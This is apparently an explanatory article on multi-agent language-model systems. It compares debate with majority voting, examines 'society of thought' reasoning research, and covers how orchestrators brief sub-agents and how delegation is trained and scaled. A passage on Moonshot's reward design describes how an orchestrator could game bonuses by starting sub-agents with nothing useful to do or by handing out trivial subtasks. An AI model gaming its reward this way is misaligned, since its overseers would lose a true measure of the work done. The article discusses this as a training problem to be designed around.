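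Personas can also change which ideas a model produces. Straub, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming*, had pairs of agents suggest ways to use new technology in medical training. Changing the pair, for example to a doctor and a virtual-reality engineer, changed the subjects the ideas covered. They measured the variety of the ideas, not their quality. Variety is useful when a person will choose from a list, but answering a question with one correct answer also requires a reliable way to choose.

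### Debate against a vote

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, the scaffold takes a majority vote. In early experiments in 2023, debate beat a single answer, but it also uses more model calls. A fairer comparison is with a majority vote among independent chains of thought, using the same number of calls.

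*Debate or Vote* (2025) compares debate with voting and finds that voting accounts for most of the gain. Voting alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because the questions that only debate answered correctly were largely offset by those that only voting answered correctly.

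*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the broadest test, covering 23 open models with up to 109 billion parameters. It compared a debate among three agents over three rounds, which produced nine answers in all, with a vote among nine independent answers. The table also shows debates in which each agent had a different persona.

| Average accuracy | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine | Debate with personas |
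|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |

Debate matched the vote on two tasks and did worse on the third, while processing 3.4 times as many tokens. Most of the extra tokens came from agents rereading one another's answers.

In the earlier voting example, where each independent chain is right 60% of the time, a vote among three chains would be right about 65% of the time and a vote among nine about 73%. A debate with three agents and three rounds also produces nine answers, but only the first three are independent. To match the nine-chain vote, the agents must correct enough errors during the discussion to raise accuracy from 65% to 73%. Ferreira and colleagues found that agents changed from wrong to right more often than from right to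 wrong, and almost all the improvement came from the first exchange. On these tasks, the corrections improved accuracy about as much as the extra independent attempts did.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that long transcripts had silently overflowed the models' contexts. Debate scored 1.8 points below voting before they corrected this, and about the same as voting afterwards. The same fault could have biased other studies against debate.

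Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) report in *The Cost of Consensus* that discussion between agents can do harm in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the worst configurations, agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, and reading other agents' reasoning led them to abandon up to 70% of their correct answers. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each agent review its own answer alone, with equal or lower accuracy.

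One result does favour debate. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer product attributes that listings only implied. Using ten calls, two agents debating for five rounds scored 87.9%, while a majority vote over ten independent calls scored 86.7%. Arrangements with more agents and two rounds scored between 85.2% and 86.8%, so the advantage depended on the arrangement. Debaters' calls also contain more text, so they cost more than the same number of independent calls.

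### Do different personas help a debate?

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether a debate improves when its personas differ more. They wrote 50 unusual personas, such as a "Zen master communicating in koans", and measured how similar each model's internal representations of them were. For a team of three, they put the similarities into a matrix S and calculated

$$D=\det(S)$$

D is 0 if two of the representations are identical and 1 if all three are unrelated. For each model, they ran 11 teams, from the lowest D to the highest.

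The three most similar personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on school maths, 4.2 on exam questions and 7.3 on common-sense questions, compared with a debate without personas. The most varied teams lost less accuracy but still did worse than agents with no persona. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that personas of any kind reduce accuracy in small models. Their evidence is narrower, because every team in the main experiments used only the unusual personas. A model that has to answer maths questions in koans might do badly for reasons that wouldn't apply to a "careful analyst".

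Debate also failed to beat voting when the agents used different underlying models. Across 80 mixed teams, debate scored 1.04 points below a vote among the same models. Copies of one model do tend to make the same mistakes, but this result shows that shared weights can't be the only reason debate failed to beat voting.

These experiments used separate agents whose first answers were independent. Personas inside one model lack even that advantage, because the second character's lines depend on what the first has written. Most of the comparisons also used small models, because the strongest models already get nearly everything right on these benchmarks.

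### Conversations that nobody asked for

Reasoning models often write chains of thought that read like a discussion, with questions, objections and changes of mind. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these models reason better partly because they simulate an exchange between different perspectives. This "society of thought" is simulated in the model's text, without separate agents.

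The study collected chains of thought for 8,262 problems in logic, maths, science and following instructions. It compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, and also included two ordinary Llama models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counted how often each chain contained a question followed by an answer, a change of perspective, a conflict between perspectives or a reconciliation of them.

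Reasoning models write longer chains, which have more room for all of these. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated

$$Y_{ij}=\sum_m\beta_m M_{m,ij}+\gamma\log(L_{ij})+\alpha+\mu_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Y is 1 if chain j on problem i shows a behaviour more than once, M marks which model wrote the chain, and L is the chain's length in words. α is a constant, μ is the effect of the problem itself, and ε is the remaining error. Each β is the difference between two models on the same problem, adjusted for length. The table gives these differences in percentage points.

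| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Changes of perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict between perspectives | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Length and the choice of problems therefore don't explain most of the differences. But the difference in conflict for DeepSeek-R1 is too small to distinguish from zero, which fits poorly with the idea that sharp internal debate distinguishes reasoning models from other models.

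DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought contained more apparent conflicts between perspectives on harder problems, with about six per chain on graduate-level science questions and 0.5 on simple logical expressions. Real debate between perspectives could produce this pattern, but so could a single line of reasoning that makes and corrects more mistakes on harder problems.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of the reasoning models' higher accuracy these behaviours explain. They put the total effect at 0.26 and the part that runs through social behaviours, either directly or through checking and similar strategies, at 0.08, but the parts they list add up to only 0.14. The estimate also relies on correlations, so it can't show that the behaviours caused the higher accuracy.

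### Turning up one internal feature

To test for a causal effect, Kim and colleagues changed a model's activations while it was writing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable. They chose feature 30939, which responds to expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!" in conversation. At every token, they added a multiple of this feature's direction d to the activations h in one layer of a small DeepSeek reasoning model:

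$$h'_t=h_t+s\,d$$

The model then tried 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which it had to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. Its accuracy was 27.1% with the feature unchanged, 54.8% with s at +10, and 23.8% with s at −10. Turning the feature up also produced more conversational text and more explicit checks.

The experiment shows that the feature affects accuracy. Kim and colleagues also repeated the test with hundreds of randomly chosen features and ruled out that any disturbance would do as well. Features linked to conversation helped more than others, but only by about four percentage points on average. Most of the 28-point gain from feature 30939 may therefore come from something more specific than a conversational style.

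The feature may help by making the model keep trying. In one puzzle, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without the change, it wrote a single paragraph and gave an answer that used numbers it hadn't been given. With the feature turned up, it wrote a much longer chain full of "Wait" and "Another idea", and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). A longer search has more chances to find a solution, whether or not it resembles a conversation. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they counted conversational behaviours, but not when they calculated the accuracy figures of 27.1% and 54.8%. A fairer comparison would make the unchanged model search for just as long.

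### Training on dialogue or monologue

Kim and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown puzzles. They rewarded correct answers and the required format, but not dialogue. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from nearly zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts also became more common, even without a direct reward. Changes of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer of them to reach an answer.

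Kim and colleagues then tested whether the form of a model's first examples affects how fast it learns. A larger model wrote two solutions to each of 600 problems, one as a dialogue between two to four characters and one as a monologue. All the solutions reached the correct answer. The researchers trained one copy of the small model on each version, using 500 problems, and then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning. A third copy had no preparatory training.

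| Preparation | Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy at step 40 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | About 38% |
| Monologue | About 28% |
| None | About 6% |

Most of the advantage over the unprepared model came from having examples at all, since monologue alone accounted for 22 of the 32 points. The two prepared Qwen models later converged, so dialogue sped up learning but hardly changed the final result. In Llama-3.2-3B the gap grew instead, and at step 150 the dialogue-trained model scored 40% while the monologue-trained model scored about 18%.

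This comparison is the best evidence that dialogue helps, because both groups trained on the same problems with correct answers. But the two versions differed in more than the number of voices. In one example, the problem requires two numbers with no common factor. In the monologue, the speaker immediately accepts 2 and 7. In the dialogue, one character wrongly rejects the pair, the other objects, and the first admits the mistake. Such dialogues give a model examples of mistakes being corrected, which would be useful in Countdown even if a single speaker made and corrected them.

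For the Llama models, Kim and colleagues joined the characters' lines into a single block of reasoning to keep the lengths comparable, so the gain in these models didn't depend on giving each speaker a separate block. To isolate the effect of having several voices, they would need to compare the dialogues with monologues of the same length that make and correct the same mistakes.

They also found that training on Countdown dialogues helped models learn more quickly to spot false political claims. They compared these models only with ones that had no preparatory training, so monologues might have helped just as much. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, also compares dialogue training only with base models, though an earlier version claimed an advantage over monologue as well.

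### Perspectives or self-correction?

Gemini also counted the perspectives in each chain, rated their personalities with a short questionnaire and described their expertise. It divided DeepSeek-R1's chain for a chemistry problem among five perspectives, including a planner, an expert who recalled similar reactions and a "Critical Verifier". It found more varied personalities and expertise in reasoning models' chains than in ordinary models' chains.

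The judge's instructions make this result hard to interpret because they listed corrections, shifts from calculating to checking, and words such as "wait" and "however" as possible signs of a new perspective. Under these rules, one person who solves a problem aloud and notices a mistake could count as two perspectives. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the true numbers. But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the test couldn't show whether the judge would split one person's thinking into several voices.

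After 120 steps of training, for example, the small Qwen model listed several combinations of numbers and then wrote, "None of these combinations seem to solve the problem." The judge assigned the list to one perspective and the comment to another. Kim and colleagues took the model's use of "we" as a sign that the personas recognised themselves as a group, but mathematicians ordinarily write "we" too.

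Evidence from the model's activations doesn't settle the question. Turning up feature 30939 activated a wider range of features that Kim and colleagues had classed as related to personality or expertise. But they classed nearly half of all features as expertise, including one for "numeric values and their mathematical operations", which a longer attempt at any arithmetic puzzle might activate. The labels are also unreliable. Feature 26139 is labelled "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" among the personality features and "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties" among the expertise features.

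The experiments do support the narrower claim that questioning an approach and trying another can help a model solve problems. But a model writing that it should reconsider doesn't prove that it is checking its answer. Scalena and colleagues found that models often write this after their answer has already settled.

Kim and colleagues decline "to take sides" on whether these chains are a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. Their results also fit a simpler account, in which training reinforces useful phrases such as "wait, let me check" and the model has no lasting representation of separate speakers. The "Critical Verifier" in the chemistry problem could then just be the passages where DeepSeek-R1 checked its work.

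## How does an orchestrator delegate work to sub-agents?

Unlike personas that share a context, a sub-agent works in a context of its own. For an orchestrator, starting one is an action like running a web search:

1. The orchestrator outputs a request to start a sub-agent, including the brief.
2. The scaffold opens a new context and puts the brief in it.
3. The sub-agent works in its own loop until it finishes or runs out of steps.
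4. The scaffold adds the sub-agent's report to the orchestrator's context and leaves out everything else the sub-agent read or wrote.

If five sub-agents each read 50,000 tokens and return 500-token reports, the orchestrator's context grows by 2,500 tokens instead of 250,000. But the orchestrator can't use anything the reports omit, such as the Leeds venue's rule about caterers.

### What goes into a brief

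Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe every agent by four parts:

$$\Phi=(I,C,T,M)$$

In one design, the orchestrator can only delegate a task or finish with an answer. It can't search or run code itself. To delegate, it specifies an instruction (I) that sets the objective and what counts as success, the context (C) it chooses to pass on, a set of tools (T) and a model (M).

The table shows a weak and a good way to delegate the room search from the Leeds example.

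| Part | Weak | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Find a venue in Leeds for 12 March. | Find up to three rooms in Leeds that seat 40, are free all day on 12 March and cost at most £1,250. For each one, report the quoted price and any rules about food or access. Another agent is arranging lunch, so don't look for caterers. |
| Context | None | The room is for a one-day meeting. The budget is £2,000 including lunch. The Mill Room is taken that day. |
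| Tools | Everything, including payments | Venue search and quote requests |
| Model | The most expensive | A cheap one, since the work is mostly looking things up |

With the weak brief, the sub-agent might choose a hall for 200 people, contact the Mill Room again or spend half its time on menus. The good brief includes a request for rules about food, so the report would probably mention the ban on outside caterers.

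Ruan and colleagues tested how much context to pass on, using 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that need web searches and other tools. They gave sub-agents either no context, the orchestrator's whole context or a selection from it. They report average scores of 86% with no context, 84% with the whole context and 96% with a selection, but their scores for each level of difficulty correspond to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers out of 50. A selection still did best, but by only four tasks. The sub-agents' standard prompt for GAIA also included the user's original question, which may be why they could answer most of the questions without other context.

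A brief can also pass on the orchestrator's mistakes. One GAIA question asks how many of twelve Chinese zodiac figures in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art have a visible hand. In the first brief, the orchestrator guessed the figures' catalogue numbers from memory, but the numbers belonged to unrelated drawings. In the second brief, it told the next sub-agent not to use them. The fifth sub-agent ran out of time, but it had noticed that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator included this in the sixth brief. The orchestrator gave the correct answer, 11, after ten attempts and about $3 in costs. Each sub-agent started afresh, so findings passed from one to the next only through the reports and briefs.

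### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a commercial product in which a lead agent delegates research to sub-agents. The lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan to external memory, because the scaffold cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several sub-agents, usually three to five at once, to research different parts of the question. Each one searches, judges the results, looks for gaps and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and either starts more sub-agents or ends the search. A separate citation agent then goes through the report and the source documents to find where each claim needs a citation.

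Some early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent research system started 50 sub-agents for a simple question, and others kept searching for sources that didn't exist. The lead agent also wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", which led one sub-agent to study the 2021 car chip shortage while two others ran the same searches on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task.

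The engineers also added rules to the lead agent's prompt about how much effort to use. Finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3–10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four sub-agents with 10–15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten sub-agents. Running sub-agents and their searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But the lead agent had to wait for the whole group to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole task. The lead agent also couldn't redirect a sub-agent that was already working.

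A system in which Claude Opus 4 led Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic doesn't give the scores, but if the figure is a relative gain, it would correspond to a rise from 40% to about 76%, for example. The system did well on questions that split into many independent searches, such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

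The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says these systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a task. It doesn't say whether the single agent in the 90.2% comparison had an equal token budget, so much of the gain may come from using more tokens.

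### Sub-agents that delegate in turn

A sub-agent can also act as an orchestrator and split its own part of the task. This resembles earlier work on "factored cognition", which divided hard questions into pieces that people could answer separately.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, use this method for texts too long for one context. Their scaffold stores the text as a variable in a Python session and tells the main model only how long it is, how it begins and how to access it. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls other models on them. To count the questions in a long list that ask for a place, it might write:

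```
answers = llm_query_batched(
    ["Does this question ask for a place? yes/no: " + q
     for q in questions])
total = answers.count("yes")
```

These few lines can start thousands of calls, whereas an orchestrator that writes out every brief is limited by how many briefs fit in its output. The system prompt reproduced in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) also includes a command called `rlm_query`, which starts another recursive model instead of making a single call. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the process as a stack of sheets. Each recursive call puts a new sheet on top, and the model sees only that sheet. When it has solved the subproblem, it passes the answer to the sheet below.

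Zhang and colleagues compared different depths of delegation. The OOLONG task requires classifying nearly every item in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires finding pairs of items that meet a condition. GPT-5 used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls.

| Score | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
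| Text in Python, no sub-calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Ordinary sub-calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| One recursive level | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Two recursive levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Most of the improvement on Pairs came from moving the text into Python, before any delegation. Adding recursion helped GPT-5 further, although Pairs has only 20 questions. Recursion made Qwen3-Coder worse on both tasks, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in its code that spread to the sub-calls. They also warn that the cost of sub-calls could grow rapidly. If every agent starts five others, three levels of delegation add 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents.

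DOLORES, the scaffold in which a model writes a new program for each task, also calls itself, and each call runs in a separate Python session. According to *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition*, it used 12.9 times as many tokens as competing scaffolds on average. To test whether this explained its higher scores, the researchers let the strongest competitor on each benchmark answer repeatedly until it had used as many tokens, then took a majority vote. Voting changed the competitors' scores by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DOLORES still did better on all four benchmarks.

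But DOLORES depended on people to show it how to split a task. For each benchmark, the researchers made up two or three similar tasks, worked through them aloud and turned their reasoning into 5–10 examples for the prompt. Without these examples, Qwen3-32B's scores fell by 70% on average. Written principles for splitting tasks left the scores slightly lower still.

### Programs that control a smaller model

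An orchestrator can also use code to control how another model writes. *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025) presents DisCIPL, a system from MIT in which a large "planner" model writes a program for a smaller "follower". The program can use the follower to generate text and to get the probability the follower assigns to a given text. A separate engine runs the program within a fixed budget. If the program fails, the planner receives the error and writes a new program, up to a set number of retries.

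Suppose the task is to write a notice of exactly 30 words that names three sponsors. An ordinary brief would state these rules, but the sub-agent might not follow them. A program could instead have the sub-agent write several drafts a few words at a time, drop any draft that can no longer meet the rules, and continue the drafts to which the sub-agent assigns the highest probability. The program would count the words, so the sub-agent wouldn't have to.

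This only works for rules that a program can check. Code can count the words in the notice but can't determine whether it would persuade anyone to come. The program could call a model to judge that, but it would then depend on the model's judgement again.

### Rewarding an orchestrator for delegating

A model can learn to delegate by imitation. Ruan and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 2,000 records of Gemini 3 Flash working as an orchestrator. Qwen3-8B's score on GAIA rose from 57.0% to 68.5% with the same sub-agents. It also made 56% more attempts, and the average cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68, so part of the gain may have come from trying more often.

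Reinforcement learning lets a model discover its own ways to delegate, but it can also teach the model not to delegate, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". Suppose an untrained orchestrator succeeds 30% of the time when it works alone and 20% when it delegates, because its briefs are poor. With practice, delegation would succeed 50% of the time. But training makes the more successful choice more common, so the model delegates less and less and never gets that practice.

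*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot dealt with this when it trained its agent swarm. The reward had three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first part rewards starting sub-agents. In the example, a bonus of 0.15 would raise the average reward for delegating to 0.35, above the 0.30 for working alone. But the orchestrator could then earn the bonus by starting sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The second part therefore rewards completed subtasks, and the third rewards the quality of the final result. An orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks, so Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero. By the end of training, the reward depended only on the final result.

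Moonshot also limited the *critical steps*, which measure how long a run takes when sub-agents work in parallel:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_t\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

At each stage t, the formula adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of its slowest sub-agent. If the Leeds orchestrator takes one step to start a room search of eight steps and a lunch search of four, the stage has 1 + 8 = 9 critical steps. Adding a third sub-agent that takes four steps does not reduce this total, but splitting the room search into two searches of four steps reduces it to five.

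The trained swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent on broad searches, and it raised the score for finding the right items from 72.8% to 79.0%. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6. Running more sub-agents at once doesn't always save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but its speed-up was no larger than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Redundant sub-agents can also make a system's speed-up look larger than it is, so *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) considers speed-up together with answer quality and total tokens.

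### Dividing the credit

When a team of agents fails, the final result doesn't show which one made the mistake. In the Leeds example, the orchestrator could have asked about catering rules, and the room sub-agent could have reported the rule without being asked. Training both on the failure might weaken good habits in whichever one wasn't at fault.

Moonshot avoided this by training only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were fixed copies of an earlier version of the model, and the training treated their reports like search results. The orchestrator therefore had to learn to write briefs that suited them. Keeping the sub-agents fixed made training more stable, but it meant they couldn't learn to write better reports.

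Even with the sub-agents held fixed, it remains unclear which of the orchestrator's many decisions mattered. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into milestones. For each milestone, the orchestrator writes a plan that assigns subtasks to agents and states which subtasks depend on others. To judge one decision, the training program keeps everything that happened before it, has the orchestrator decide again, and reruns the rest of the task. For example, it might return to the point where the orchestrator had a list of Leeds halls, then compare a plan to request all the quotes at once with one to request them one at a time.

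If k of the n runs that follow a decision succeed, the reward for performance is

$$R_{\text{perf}}=1-\frac{B(k+1,\,2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\,n-k+1)}$$

where B is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the decision leads to success more often than one that failed in all n runs. One success in one run gives 0.83 and four in four give 0.996, whereas a simple average would give 1 for both. The formula has a weakness, because four successes in eight runs give 0.985, almost as much as four in four. Even so, using the simple average instead lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points.

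A second reward favours decisions that use fewer resources than the alternatives tried at the same point, and a third depends on whether milestones and plans are complete and can run. Removing the second reward lowered scores by at most 1.7 points but raised token use by 24–82%. Replacing the branching runs with ordinary independent ones lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.2 points.

Liu and colleagues gave no bonus for parallel work, yet the trained orchestrator ran 17–40% of its calls to other agents in parallel. Serial collapse is less of a risk in this system because the orchestrator must assign every subtask to another agent. It could still give the whole task to one agent, but the scaffold automatically runs any independent subtasks in parallel.

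### Sub-agents that ask for a better brief

In most of these systems, a sub-agent with a bad brief has to finish or fail before the orchestrator can correct it. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, POrchestra, in which sub-agents can pause and ask for changes. The sub-agent reports its progress, the change it wants and the evidence for it. The orchestrator can change the goal, context, tools or step limit, or stop the sub-agent. Unless stopped, the sub-agent then continues with its earlier work still in context. If every hall in Leeds were full on 12 March, for example, the room sub-agent could ask whether to search nearby towns.

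These requests also provide training data about individual briefs. After each one, the model that serves as orchestrator judges whether its own earlier decision caused the problem. A vague goal counts against the brief, but a change of plan by the user doesn't. If the brief was at fault, the model writes a hint on how to improve it. The training program adds the hint H to the orchestrator's original context s, then trains the model to make similar choices without it. It does this by reducing

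$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,H)\big)$$

which measures how far the model's probabilities without the hint differ from its probabilities with it. The training also rewards success on the whole task, as other methods do.

When the researchers removed tools at random during a run, POrchestra recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. On GAIA2, where conditions can change during a task, POrchestra with DeepSeek-V4-Flash sub-agents completed 55.5% of the tasks, compared with 43.0% for AOrchestra and 44.5% for a single agent.

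POrchestra's advantage over AOrchestra on the original GAIA is doubtful. With Gemini 3 Flash, POrchestra scored 78.2% and AOrchestra 76.4%, but Ruan and colleagues had reported 80.0% for AOrchestra with the same model.

The training results suggest that the requests help, but modestly. Feng and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter orchestrator by imitation, then continued with reinforcement learning.

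| Training | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Plus reward for success | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Plus reward for success and hints from requests | 77.9% | 49.2% |

On GAIA, rewarding success accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement over imitation. On GAIA2, where a brief can go out of date while a sub-agent works, the hints accounted for more than half of the improvement.

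## When do sub-agents do better than a single agent?

Sub-agents can work in parallel, each in a short, focused context, but every brief or report passed between agents leaves out some of the information its writer had.

Information theory sets a limit on what survives a handoff. If X is everything a sub-agent read, R is the report it wrote from X, and Y is the right answer to the user's question, then

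$$I(Y;R)\le I(Y;X)$$

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. However well the sub-agent writes, its report can't reveal more about the answer than its material did. A single agent with all the material in its context avoids this loss, but only if it uses the material well. InfoQ (2026) lists problems that Anthropic has identified in long runs. A model may stop before the job is done, favour its own conclusions when it checks them, or gradually lose sight of its goal. A short report can therefore be more useful to an orchestrator than the full material, even though it contains less information.

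### Why the budget must be equal

Teams of agents usually use more computation than single agents, and extra computation can raise scores by itself. Suppose an agent reading a program has a 30% chance of finding each bug. Five agents reading it independently would find about 83% of the bugs, because 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. But one agent could do equally well by reading the program five times in fresh contexts and combining its lists of bugs. Extra computation may also explain some or all of the 90.2% gain that Anthropic reported for its research system.

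With an equal budget, the result depends more on the task. Suppose each side gets 40 model calls, and the task consists of four separate searches that take eight calls each. A single agent uses 32 calls to search and has eight left to write its answer. An orchestrator with four sub-agents can divide the calls in the same way, but the searches run at the same time, so the job takes as long as 16 calls in a row. If the task is instead a chain of 32 steps that each depend on the one before, the sub-agents have to wait for one another, so the team saves no time. It also has fewer calls left for the task, because it uses some on briefs and reports.

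### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with teams while keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied "societies of thought".) They tested five arrangements:

- A single agent does all the work in one context.
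- In an independent team, agents work without communicating, and the scaffold joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator delegates to sub-agents, then reviews and combines their results.
- In a decentralised team, agents discuss the task directly with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets sub-agents exchange some messages.

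The experiment used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running these models in five arrangements on four benchmarks gave 180 configurations. Two more benchmarks, each run with eight models, brought the total to 260. No team had more than four agents.

The table shows results from the study's revised preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain in financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

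| Task | Single agent's success | Change with independent team | Change with centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research, with a gain of 9.2%, and on office tasks, with a gain of 5.6%. Using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team, but it made a large difference on some tasks.

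The run records show why finance and Minecraft gave opposite results. To research a merger, a single agent searched the news, then searched company filings, then followed up leads one at a time, and its research was too narrow. A centralised team gave news and regulation to one agent, filings to another and the effect on operations to a third. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting, which was the only necessary job of the three.

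Kim and colleagues equalised the maximum number of steps, but the teams still used more of them in practice. They define efficiency as success divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent. A single agent scored 0.466. A hybrid team succeeded almost as often, 45.2% of the time, but took 6.15 times as many turns, so its efficiency was

$$\frac{0.452}{6.15}\approx0.074$$

The extra turns may explain part of the gain in finance. The teams' losses in Minecraft are more striking because they came despite the extra turns.

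### The 45% threshold

The journal version concludes that the best predictor of whether a team will help is how often a single agent already succeeds. Above a certain level, more agents are unlikely to improve the result. The revised preprint puts this level at about 45% and derives it from a statistical model of all 260 configurations. If P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, the main terms for the effect of adding agents are

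$$0.040-0.236\,P$$

This is zero when P is about 0.17. Adding agents raises the predicted score when P is below that point and lowers it when P is above. But the first number is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Varying only that number across its interval moves the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above, so 45% is only a rough guide.

A team doesn't always help when a single agent's success rate is low. Single agents succeeded on only 34.4% of command-line tasks, yet centralised teams did worse. A team may also help above the threshold if the task divides well. OpenAI's models reportedly went from 46.5% to 79% on financial analysis under an orchestrator, though the exact gain is doubtful because the centralised scores given for the three companies average 72%, while the overall figure is 63.1%.

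The finance tasks divide more easily than the Minecraft tasks, and a single agent succeeds on them less often, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters more. A better test would use tasks that divide easily but that one agent already does well, and tasks whose steps must be done in order and that one agent does badly.

On the two benchmarks that Kim and colleagues added later, the threshold correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of configurations. Each configuration had only 20 tasks, so the result on a single task changed the score by five percentage points. Kim and colleagues now call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

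### What a 17-fold increase in errors means

The most quoted figure from this research is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. Hybrid teams amplify them 5.1 times and decentralised teams 7.8 times. Kim and Liu (2026) explain in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for Google, that an orchestrator can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer, while an independent team has no such check.

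These figures estimate, from the tokens in the records, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time and independent teams 63.0%, so the teams' failure rate was 1.18 times as high, not 17 times.

The evidence that the spread of errors caused the lower scores is also mixed. The revised preprint found no statistically significant effect of error amplification, alone or combined with the number of tools, after accounting for other measures of coordination. The journal version reports a significant effect when error amplification is combined with the single agent's success rate (P = 0.030).

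### How the conclusions changed

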